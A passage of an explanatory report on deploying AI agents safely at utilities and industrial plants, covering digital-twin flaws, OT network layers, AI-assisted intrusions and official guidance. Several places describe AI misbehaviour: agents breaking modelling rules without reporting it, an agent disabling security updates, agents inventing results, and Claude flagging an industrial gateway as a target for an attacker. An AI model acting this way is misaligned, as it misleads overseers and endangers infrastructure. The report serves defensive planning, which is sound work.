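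The second flaw was in a feature that lets a twin forward a request to another system, for example to run an operation on a machine. The server didn't check the request's destination, so an attacker who could reach the twin could make it send requests into internal networks, including industrial networks that the attacker couldn't reach directly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7412* (2026) scores this flaw at 8.6. INCIBE published both entries on 5 May 2026, and both flaws affect versions before 2.0.0-milestone-10.

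Installations that use the MongoDB database were still vulnerable after upgrading to that version. Eclipse Foundation's *Unauthenticated Arbitrary File Write via AAS Thumbnail in Eclipse BaSyx V2* describes another file-writing flaw that affected them, which the developers fixed in milestone 13. Eclipse Foundation's *ABAC authorization bypass via trailing slash route normalization* describes an access control flaw in a separate edition of BaSyx, written in Go. Two parts of the software interpreted the same web address differently, so a request could bypass the access rules and reach protected data. Version 1.0.1 fixes this flaw.

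These are ordinary software flaws that don't depend on an AI agent, and the records contain no reports of actual attacks. They matter to agents because an attacker who controls the server can change the data an agent uses to plan. The forwarding flaw also weakens network restrictions, because even if the utility allows its agent to contact only the digital twin, the twin may be able to contact much more.

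According to MeriTalk's summary, NIST advises a zero-trust model for digital twins, in which every component protects itself against all the others. A pump controller, for example, wouldn't accept a command merely because it came from the twin's server. If the twin only needs to receive data, the utility could also block the server from opening connections to the industrial network.

### Planning models as protected information

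A detailed model of a network shows where it is weakest, which is useful to both planners and attackers. US law protects some of this information about the electricity grid as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII). CEII covers specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not a facility's location alone.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, treats the power-flow models that transmission companies file each year as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), so the public can't obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. FERC can give copies to people with a legitimate need, such as consultants. Recipients must sign a non-disclosure agreement, use the data only for the stated purpose, store it securely and discuss it only with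 other authorised recipients.

A consultant who gives such a model to an agent may therefore break the agreement without publishing anything. AgentiGrid, for example, includes details of the network in the text it sends to the language model, which may run on an outside company's servers. Konjicija and Peleš avoided the problem by using a synthetic grid. A consultant using real data would first have to check whether the agreement allows the AI provider to receive it, and whether the provider keeps copies.

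Running a model on the company's own computers avoids sending data outside the company, but may reduce quality. In Frochte and Schmidt's tests, the smallest openly available model, which could run on local hardware, produced accurate models of the simulated devices only in some runs. Two of the leading commercial models succeeded every time.

The agent's output can be more sensitive than its input. A list of the 20 most damaging pairs of outages would save an attacker from having to run the study. The same information may end up in the agent's memory and logs, so the company needs to protect those as carefully as the original model. FERC's rules don't cover the water utility, but its hydraulic model might show which two pumps keep a hospital supplied.

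### What standards for checking simulations require

Engineers have long had standards for deciding whether to trust a simulation. These standards distinguish verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. The simulation for pump A could pass verification even though it described the station incorrectly that day.

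NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is among the best-known standards of its kind. It has 43 requirements and a scale for rating evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas. The highest level for validation requires all of a model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system. A water utility is not obliged to follow the standard. Even within NASA, each programme decided whether to apply the first edition, according to a NASA presentation (2010).

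The standard's original brief, which GlobalSpec reproduces, covers several of the failures described here. It called for a process to revalidate models using operational data, a plan to deal with changes in the system being modelled, and a way for users to give feedback when results "appear unrealistic or defy explanation". The agent in the coating simulation failed on this last point, because it found an explanation for a result that it should have questioned.

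These requirements make sense whoever runs the simulation, but they don't settle whether an agent may run it. NASA's handbook for the previous edition notes that the standard doesn't prescribe who is responsible for the work. The standard therefore doesn't rule out an agent, but a company would have to decide how to apply a requirement such as training. An agent's competence may not last as a trained person's usually does, because a supplier can replace the agent's model overnight.

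Two other guides, ASME V&V 10 for computational solid mechanics and the guidelines of the engineering association NAFEMS, focus on comparing a model with physical experiments. Frochte and Schmidt point out that both assume that the supplier chose the model's components, knows the laws of physics and describes the work truthfully. Their agents sometimes broke the rules on permitted components without reporting it. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting the model file itself, comparing it with the agent's report, and checking that the model obeys physical laws such as conservation of energy.

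The utility could adapt this by letting the agent run studies only with a hydraulic model that an engineer has validated. It could also have ordinary software record the model's version, the list of available pumps and the time of the last data update with each result. The supervisor could then see that a study from Monday listed pump B, which broke down on Tuesday, as available.

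## What changes when an agent can reach industrial equipment?

So far, the water utility's agent couldn't switch off a pump, because it only filed requests for people to act on. Suppose the utility now wants it to run some pumps itself, for example to fill the reservoirs at night when electricity is cheaper. A bad command, whether from an attacker or the model's own mistake, could then reach machinery without a person reviewing it first. Some controls that protect business software also don't work on the equipment that runs a plant.

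### Why office security doesn't transfer directly

Mistakes with industrial equipment can cause physical damage that nobody can undo, whereas a finance department can often recover a wrong payment. For example, abruptly stopping a large pump can cause a pressure surge that bursts the water main. Engineers therefore distinguish safety, which concerns physical harm, from security, which concerns information and systems. The two can conflict. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could keep an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency.

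Timing also matters more, because a controller may have to respond within a fraction of a second, and in the same way every time. A language model on a supplier's servers usually takes seconds, depends on an internet connection, and may answer the same question differently on different days. It could choose which reservoir to fill tonight but couldn't replace the controller that keeps the pressure steady.

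Plants also keep equipment for decades. Many controllers use old protocols such as Modbus, which in its original form has no way to check who sent a command, so the controller carries out commands from any device that can reach it over the network. Such a controller can't check the certificates and short-lived tokens described in section four. Another device has to check the agent's identity and permissions before passing on the command, and an attacker who gets past that device can command the controller without a credential.

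Operators can't restart industrial equipment whenever they like. It runs almost constantly, which leaves few chances to patch or test it, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Even an ordinary network scan can take an old device offline, so an agent that explored the network after a failed call could cause an outage without sending a command to stop a pump. Old controllers also log very little, so the operator might never learn what the agent had sent unless another system recorded it.

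### The layers between the office and the pump

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, which arranges systems in levels from the machinery up to the business.

| Level | What it contains | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Work orders, the outage calendar and the agent |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | A database of past pressures and flows, known as a historian |
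| 2 | Supervisory systems | The screens on which operators watch and stop pumps |
| 1 | Controllers | The programmable logic controller (PLC) that starts and stops pump A |
| 0 | Field devices | The pressure sensor and the pump's motor |

A pressure reading goes from the sensor through the PLC to the operators' screens, and then to the historian. A copy then goes to the business network for the digital twin to use. A command to stop pump A normally starts at level 2, when an operator presses a button, and goes down to the PLC and the motor. The agent is at level 4, so its command would have to cross the boundary between the business network and the plant.

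Most plants put a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, at that boundary. Several devices can control the traffic through it. A firewall allows only the connections on its list. A jump host is a computer that engineers outside the plant must log in to before they can reach anything inside. A secure gateway transfers data between the two networks in a controlled form. A data diode is hardware that lets data out but can't carry anything back.

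A firewall may let a command through if an engineer adds a temporary exception and forgets to remove it. A data diode has no such setting, but it blocks useful commands as well as harmful ones, so the utility couldn't use one on a connection the agent was supposed to use to run pumps.

Real networks often depart from the model. Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* describes pumps and controllers that once ran in isolation and now exchange data with cloud dashboards, tablets and suppliers' service portals. If a pump supplier's portal can change settings on the PLC, anyone with a login to the portal has a route from the office to level 1. The utility should look for such routes before it gives the agent an account on any outside service.

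### What AI has already done near industrial controls

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the best-documented attack, an intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models compromised the utility's office network in January 2026. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target without being asked to look for one. The attempts to get into the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the utility's operational technology (OT).

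The case suggests that utilities can no longer count on intruders overlooking or misunderstanding their plant systems. A model that can recognise a gateway for an attacker can also do so as a company's own agent, for example when a pressure reading is missing and it looks for another source.

Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new industrial capabilities, and that it had not seen AI compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously in real attacks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in more recent tests at an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. The findings are compatible because Dragos was describing what investigators have seen attackers do, while the laboratory result shows what models can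 do in a test. But a utility that plans several years ahead should give more weight to the laboratory result.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a different outcome from a test by Forescout. Its researchers worked on an industrial controller for hours with Claude's help, and the process ultimately "bricked" the device, leaving it unusable. Water utilities and others use controllers that researchers have tested in this way, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

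Agents often work by trial and error. When the utility's agent finds that a week is unsuitable for an overhaul, it simulates the next one. The failed simulation does no damage, but a failed attempt on a live controller may destroy the hardware. The Forescout result comes from a security test, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in routine operation, but it is a good reason to keep an agent from experimenting on equipment that the utility needs.

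Many attackers don't need advanced AI. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an August warning from US agencies that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against exposed Siemens controllers in water, energy and other sectors. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. Even careful limits on an agent's account do little to protect a pump that attackers can reach directly.

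### The four principles of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the official guidance that deals most directly with agents that can reach industrial equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published it on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and explicitly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

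The first principle is to understand AI, including its risks and how staff may come to depend on it. The second is to consider whether AI suits the industrial use, or whether an established technology would do. The third is to set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and testing away from live equipment. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI system and the plant can withstand its failure.

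The agencies write that tools like language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible information. They place language models and agents mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and describe simpler predictive models as typical of the levels below.

However, it isn't always obvious which decisions concern safety. Choosing a week to overhaul pump A is a safety decision if it leaves a hospital or the fire hydrants without pressure, even though it looks like ordinary maintenance. The utility itself would have to decide which choices concern safety, preferably by listing the pumps and times of year for which an engineer must always make the choice.

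The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, or an intermediary passes it on, without giving the AI persistent access to the OT network. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and staging areas that the operator audits. Under this advice, an agent could still hold a lasting account in the maintenance system, but not inside the plant, where standing access would be most dangerous.

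The agencies also state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, but don't forbid it. They warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. For AI that changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person must step in.

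Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before they switch back, and their safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. They may not be able to sustain manual operation for long, though, as the SANS survey in section one suggested.

The principles are sensible but leave most of the engineering to the operator. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. Their worked example, a fictional tool that predicts generator failures, covers only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could leave a town without power.

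### Zero trust, NIST's guide and IEC 62443

Under zero trust, introduced in section five, no component trusts another by default. Blocking a command to open a relief valve may be dangerous, whereas briefly blocking a payment is only a nuisance. CISA and its co-authors write that applying the office version of zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". They therefore call for emergency access with strict auditing, and for other protections around devices too old to verify who is contacting them.

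Several of their recommendations would help when an agent can reach plant equipment. Plants should not connect their identity systems directly to the office's, so the agent's business account would not work on the pump controls. Operators can set read and write permissions for individual values in a controller, which would let an agent read pump A's flow but not change its speed. Control and safety systems should be separate. Every change should go through engineering, safety and operational reviews, often with an outage request, and staff should make a full backup before and after.

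However, the zero trust guidance is not about AI. None of its headings mention AI, and its chapters on governance, assets and network segmentation don't mention AI agents. One heading compares "agent-based" and "agentless" tools, but there "agent" means a small program installed on a device.

The broader American reference is NIST's SP 800-82, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, whose current final edition is the third revision (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (January 2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on technologies including AI, machine learning and digital twins. NIST released the draft fourth revision that September. Its announcement, also titled *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists new material on water systems, network monitoring and zero trust, but does not mention AI or agents.

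The ISA/IEC 62443 series is the main international family of standards for industrial cyber security. Mimoso's *Tatyana Bolton on IEC 62443 as a Global OT Security Standard* describes the International Society of Automation (ISA) as its governing body. Under the series, engineers group parts of a plant with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. ISA published a paper in August 2024 on how to use the series to achieve the aims of zero trust, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*.

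IEC 62443-3-3, which sets requirements for whole systems, dates from 2013, long before LLM agents. It requires plants to identify people, software processes and devices. An agent's program would count as a software process, so the utility could apply the standard to it. Like the certificate in section four, however, this wouldn't reveal a change of model.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it name AI agents? |
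|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI principles, December 2025 | Published, voluntary | Yes, in its scope and definitions |
| CISA's zero trust guidance, April 2026 | Published recommendations | Not in its headings or its chapters on governance, assets and segmentation |
| SP 800-82, fourth revision | Draft; comments closed on 30 November | NIST's announcement doesn't mention them |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Published standard, 2013 | No, but its rules for software processes would apply |

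The documents that don't mention agents may still be more useful to an engineer, because they explain how to build the boundary. The AI principles give the reasons for keeping an agent on the business side of it.

### Three designs for the utility's agent

In the most cautious design, the agent only gives advice. The plant sends pressures and pump states through a data diode to the digital twin, and the agent recommends a week for the overhaul. A planner then decides and types in the request. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use it to give bad advice or leak data, but not to file a request or reach a pump.

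The agent's connection has to be read-only, as well as its account. If the agent queried the PLC directly through a read-only account, the network would still carry its messages into the plant. An attacker might use the same path for something else, and a burst of queries might overload an old controller. With the diode, the agent can query only a copy of the data.

In the utility's present design, the agent files the request itself, rather than leaving that to the planner. This saves the planner some typing and keeps a complete record in one place. The data can still leave the plant through a diode, because the request stays in the business software until the supervisor approves it and an operator stops the pump. The design also fits the agencies' suggestion that operators put recommendations from passive AI systems through their existing change process.

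The weakness of operator approval is that people approve bad requests, particularly when the request and the simulation contain the same mistake. But the operator works at level 2 and can test the actual plant, as with pump B in section five, which gives protection that no check within the business software provides.

In the third design, the agent controls pumps directly, within limits that separate safety equipment enforces. It sends "stop pump A" to a gateway, which checks the agent's identity and compares the command with a short list of permitted ones. The gateway might allow the agent to start and stop three pumps but never to change a controller's program. If both checks pass, the gateway sends the command to the PLC. A safety controller with no connection to the agent monitors the reservoir through its own level sensor and can override the PLC.

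Suppose the agent stops pump A while pump B is out for repair. Pump C supplies 500 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 900, so the reservoir, which holds 2,000 cubic metres, loses 400 an hour. If the safety controller acts when the reservoir falls to 1,200 cubic metres, it restarts A after two hours and locks the agent out. A and C together supply 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so the reservoir slowly refills, and customers notice no disruption.

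If a repair crew has already taken pump A apart, the safety controller can't restart it, and the reservoir will be empty three hours later. Giving an agent direct control is therefore much easier to defend for actions that equipment can reverse, such as pausing a pump for an hour, than for starting an overhaul.

The safety equipment also protects only against dangers that its designers anticipated. An agent could overheat a pump's motor by stopping and starting the pump every few minutes, even while keeping the reservoir within its limits. The gateway would need another rule, perhaps a maximum of four starts an hour. Attackers can also reach safety equipment even when it is separate. CISA's list of malware built for industrial systems includes Trisis, which targeted safety controllers.

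This design can comply with the December 2025 principles because the safety controller, not the language model, makes the safety decisions. But it departs from the preference for one-way data flows, and the utility would have to build, test and maintain the gateway's rules. The utility should keep the approval design for overhauls, where it would gain almost nothing from this one because a person has to take the pump apart anyway.

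### Does the case for automation hold up?

Supporters of automation can point to speed, staffing and fewer operator errors. CISA and its partners accept that AI may make infrastructure more efficient, save money and improve maintenance schedules, but they offer no measurements. The fictional generator project's figures, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, are targets.

A burst main or an overheating motor needs a fast response, but conventional controllers already react to such events in a fraction of a second, and a language model would be slower. Decisions about reservoirs and overhauls leave far more time. In the pump B example, the reservoir would have taken five hours to empty, so a supervisor's ten-minute check would have used about 3% of the time available. The Booz Allen result is a better argument for speed in defending against intruders. If an intruder can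 move equipment within minutes, the utility may need software that isolates part of the network before anyone has read the alarm, provided that the isolated part can keep running on its own.

Staffing is a stronger argument for using an agent. A small utility may have one operator on duty at night for several pumping stations, and an agent could watch all of them at once. But somebody also has to test the agent, keep the gateway's rules current and investigate odd behaviour, and a utility that is short of operators will struggle to find that person. CISA and its partners also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Operators would need to practise those skills, which would take up part of the time the agent saved.

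Agents may reduce some kinds of error but add others. Software doesn't get tired or skip a step in a checklist, but it can flood operators with false alarms, which distract them and lead to further mistakes. Even a tool that seems accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks 20 pumps once a week for 50 weeks, and 10 of those 1,000 checks come shortly before a failure. If it catches nine of the 10 and wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of the other 990, operators get about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false.

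The grid and water-network experiments in section five don't support handing control to agents either. They used simulations and older models. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to outperform the utility's existing automation as well as a tired operator.

A conventional program could fill reservoirs at night by following the electricity price and stopping at fixed levels, which would probably capture most of the savings. A language model is more useful when the relevant information comes in words, such as an email about a festival that will raise demand on Saturday. It could read the email and propose a higher reservoir level for Friday night, which the operator could enter if it looked reasonable.

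## What do standards and official guidance ask of organisations?

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the official advice that best fits the water utility's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, from across the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published it on 1 May 2026 for governments, critical infrastructure and industry.

### Five categories of risk

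The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, as in the procurement scenario in section two. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.

Behaviour risks arise when agents act in unexpected or harmful ways. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small flaw causes several agents to keep replanning and passing tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then produce made-up results, which other agents use as if they were correct.

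Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the data and a third makes the transfer, the cause of a wrong payment may not be obvious, especially if the agents' logs are separate.

One event can fall into several categories. If the utility's agent obeys a planted note about pump 4, the agencies would class that as a behaviour risk, but the agent's broad permissions also let the request through, and a shared login would hide who filed it. The behaviour category also includes both hijacked agents and agents that overstep on their own, although the two need different responses. The categories are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in advance than for classifying incidents.

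### "Low-risk" tasks in mission-critical work

At its strictest, the guidance says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But its first sentence describes agents as already supporting "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence.

The two statements can both be true, because one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. A power station also has low-risk tasks, such as sorting old manuals. But a strict limit to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with what the agencies recommend later, which is that several agents should approve moderate-stakes actions and a person should approve high-stakes actions as well. These approvals would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies' conclusion also advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones may follow.

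CISA's announcement of the guidance (2026) advises against giving agents broad access to critical systems, but it leaves out the strictest recommendation, the low-risk limit.

The agencies don't define "low-risk", although they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An outage request at the utility is easy to withdraw while it waits in the queue, but once approved it could empty the reservoir, as the overhaul of pump A in section five showed. Filing requests is therefore low-risk only if the supervisor reliably catches the bad ones, and the experiments on human approval give little reason to assume that. The utility could let the agent file requests for stations with plenty of spare capacity, and have its planners file those for the station that supplies the hospital.

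The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If planners dislike filing outage requests because the form has 30 fields, a shorter form might save as much time without adding an agent that could be hijacked.

### Demands from design to operation

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, arranged by stage. Those on design are mainly for developers, those on development for developers and vendors, and those on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The utility is an operator, but it can use the design and development lists to question its supplier.

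At the design stage, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and its software should set explicit limits on what it can plan. People should be able to watch a task, interrupt it and reverse its results. For the utility, reversing the results would mean withdrawing every request from a particular run. Developers should also keep earlier versions so that an operator can return to one that worked. If the supplier hosts the model, though, the utility can return to an earlier version only while the supplier still offers it.

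The agencies recommend deploying agents with restricted access and expanding it in phases. The utility might begin with an agent that only gives advice, then let it file requests for one pumping station. The organisation should decide who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, write explicit "do-not-do" rules, and set the agent to stop and consult a person when it is uncertain.

During operation, the organisation should compare the agent's current goals with an approved baseline and check critical outputs against several sources. It should also commission security tests aimed specifically at the agent, including tests of whether it can get around its own safeguards.

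The agencies don't rank these practices, which is a problem for a small utility that can't afford them all. Some, such as using interpretability tools to examine an agent's decisions, are still closer to research than to routine IT work. The utility would do better to start by giving the agent its own account, having the maintenance system enforce narrow limits on it, and testing that staff can suspend the agent at night.

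Under the phased approach, the agencies want organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more access, but they also write that the limits of current methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". In CAISI's test in section two, new attacks succeeded far more often than known ones against the same model. The utility therefore has good reason to reduce an agent's access after a bad result, but only weak evidence that it can safely expand access after a good one.

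### AI security within existing frameworks

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT.

This is sensible advice for the utility, which presumably already reviews accounts, tests backups and practises for incidents. Adding the agent to those routines costs less than building separate ones for AI, and the people responsible already know the systems. Many of the failures in earlier sections also had familiar causes, such as shared logins.

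The agencies acknowledge that relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. An annual access review may be enough for a human planner whose duties rarely change, but a supplier could update an agent's model months before the next review. Existing frameworks need some additions, which NIST has been trying to write since 2025.

### How NIST's documents fit together

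NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that any organisation might aim for. Version 2.0, published in 2024, groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's SP 800-53 is a much more detailed catalogue of over 1,000 security controls and enhancements, from which an organisation selects those it needs.

NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework and its catalogue of security controls to AI. The Cyber AI Profile will explain what the Framework's outcomes mean for AI, and the control overlays will do the same for the catalogue's controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* presents the overlays as a complement to the Profile and to NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework.

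The utility's agent account shows how these documents connect. Outcome PR.AA-01 of the Cybersecurity Framework is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. Sample text for the Profile, in slides from a public meeting in May (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, 2026), adds that AI systems should have unique, traceable identities and access only to the data and tools they need. The sample text gives this top priority for organisations securing their own AI systems, and refers them to controls in SP 800-53, including AC-02 on managing accounts.

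AC-02 requires regular reviews of accounts but leaves the frequency blank. An overlay can recommend a value for such a blank. For an agent that files outage requests, it might suggest a review every month and whenever the supplier changes the model. The utility would then have a schedule specific enough for an auditor to check.

Megas, Cuthill and their co-authors at NIST and the research organisation MITRE released a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* on 16 December 2025. It covers the security of an organisation's own AI systems, the use of AI for cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It also applies to infrastructure, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* cites power grids that use AI to balance loads as an example.

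NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that the draft received more than 1,400 comments, including requests for more about agents. At the May meeting, NIST offered to write a separate section on agents, add agent material to every outcome, or revise only the outcomes where agents matter most. It preferred the last option because it would keep the Profile's structure and concentrate on the largest effects.

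That suits a company that already works through the Framework outcome by outcome. A utility buying its first agent would probably prefer a separate section, since it would otherwise have to collect the relevant sentences from the whole document. An overlay for agents could provide a single list, if NIST finishes it.

### The agent standards initiative

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched a programme to promote standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative itself sets no requirements for companies. Its aims include security, faster adoption and American leadership in standards bodies.

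Its early work was mostly gathering opinions. NIST received over 500 responses to the request for information on agent security mentioned in section four, and said they would inform the overlay for agents. CAISI also planned meetings about barriers to adoption in healthcare, finance and education, but the slides don't mention water or energy.

An agent-specific overlay or profile was among the most common requests in the responses, according to the Technology Policy Institute. A filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach. If reliability meant the share of outage requests that are correct, a utility filing 1,000 requests a year would get one wrong every year at 99.9% and one every century at 99.999%. None of the NIST documents described here sets such a threshold.

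### What NIST has published for agents

NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. When it renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text on the project page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. Earlier documents still use the old name, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names.

In that outline, NIST (2026) planned an introductory volume and four overlays, with agents last. It expected to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST manager, gave a faster schedule for agents. She expected the Profile and the predictive overlay in the summer, and the agent overlay in late summer or early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

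The October project page contained neither overlay. The Profile is also late. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists nothing newer than the preliminary draft, so an organisation's plans shouldn't depend on the 2027 date.

The predictive outline is useful to the water utility because one of its two examples is a model that analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automatically creates work orders. The utility's agent could start an overhaul from such a work order. For this kind of system, NIST proposes controls for least privilege, configuration changes, trusted sources of input and fail-safe procedures. The utility could apply the configuration-change control to its agent now by requiring an engineer to assess each new model before it goes into use.

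However, the outline assumes that the organisation already has a working risk-management process and uses the catalogue's moderate baseline, a large set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Many of the water systems that attackers reached through default passwords fall far short of that baseline. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was reasonable.

The overlays also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The agent's email to the factory, described in section three, was outside the agent's job but might affect none of these. An overlay for agents would need to cover unauthorised actions as well as threats to information.

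On 9 November, NIST published a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI and defences against them. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft should help with the overlay, because the overlay project matches each attack in NIST's earlier list with controls from the catalogue, and so needs a list of attacks on agents before it can choose controls for them. The draft provides that list, but an organisation would still have to select the controls itself.

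NIST's other recent work fills only part of the gap. Its paper on agent identity is a project proposal, and the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its general incident response guide, SP 800-61, doesn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST now lists updating the guide as future work.

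### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppliers can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't possible with the Five Eyes guidance. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

To get the certificate, the organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and explain its choices. The standard's annex lists 38 possible controls. The organisation must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor then examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the organisation follows its own procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits in between.

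The certificate covers the management system, not any particular agent. The auditor doesn't try to hijack the agent with planted text, and the standard doesn't set a maximum rate of successful attacks or prescribe which permissions an agent may hold. A supplier could assess a risk carefully, document its reasons for accepting it, and keep its certificate while selling an agent that the utility would consider unsafe.

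The utility should also read the scope on the certificate. If it covers only the supplier's customer-service chatbot, the certificate provides no assurance about the maintenance-planning agent. Even if the scope includes the agent, the supplier's audit does not cover the utility's own decisions about accounts and permissions.

The certificate still has some value, because a certified supplier should have someone responsible for the agent, a record of known risks and a procedure for handling changes. The utility can ask for evidence of all three, and will learn more from it than from the certificate.

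### Security standards from ISO and ETSI

ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks on AI systems. It describes threats across a system's life, such as poisoned training data and model theft, and explains how to detect and reduce them. It became a draft international standard in 2025. A company citing it in a contract should name the exact edition, because the text can change before the final version.

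ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so auditors can't certify a company against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. A company could use it to identify threats, then manage them through its ISO/IEC 42001-certified management system. ISO/IEC 27090 covers AI systems in general, and threats to a model's training data are mostly the supplier's concern. A utility that uses an agent would have to add the risks from the agent's access to the utility's software.

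EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice and contains 13 principles, covering stages from design to the disposal of data and models. Different requirements apply to developers, to organisations that control a system's data and to those that operate the system, as the utility would.

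Two of its requirements apply to all AI systems but are particularly relevant to agents. An AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs to function, and the organisation should assess the risk of those permissions. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. The supplier and the utility would therefore have to agree whether the supplier's March update to the utility's agent was major and required new tests.

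EN 304 223 is voluntary. It is a European standard, but that alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard, which can help a company show that it complies with EU law.

### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This voluntary framework asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. It asks organisations to judge each use by factors such as the sensitivity of the data and whether the agent's actions are reversible, rather than confining agents to low-risk tasks as the Five Eyes agencies do.

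Singapore's approach is easier to apply to the utility's agent, because the organisation decides about each action instead of debating whether maintenance planning is "low-risk". But it also gives an organisation more freedom to rationalise a risky use. The framework usefully recommends training users so that they don't lose the basic knowledge that the agent's work depends on. For the utility, this means having planners who can still schedule an overhaul without the agent.

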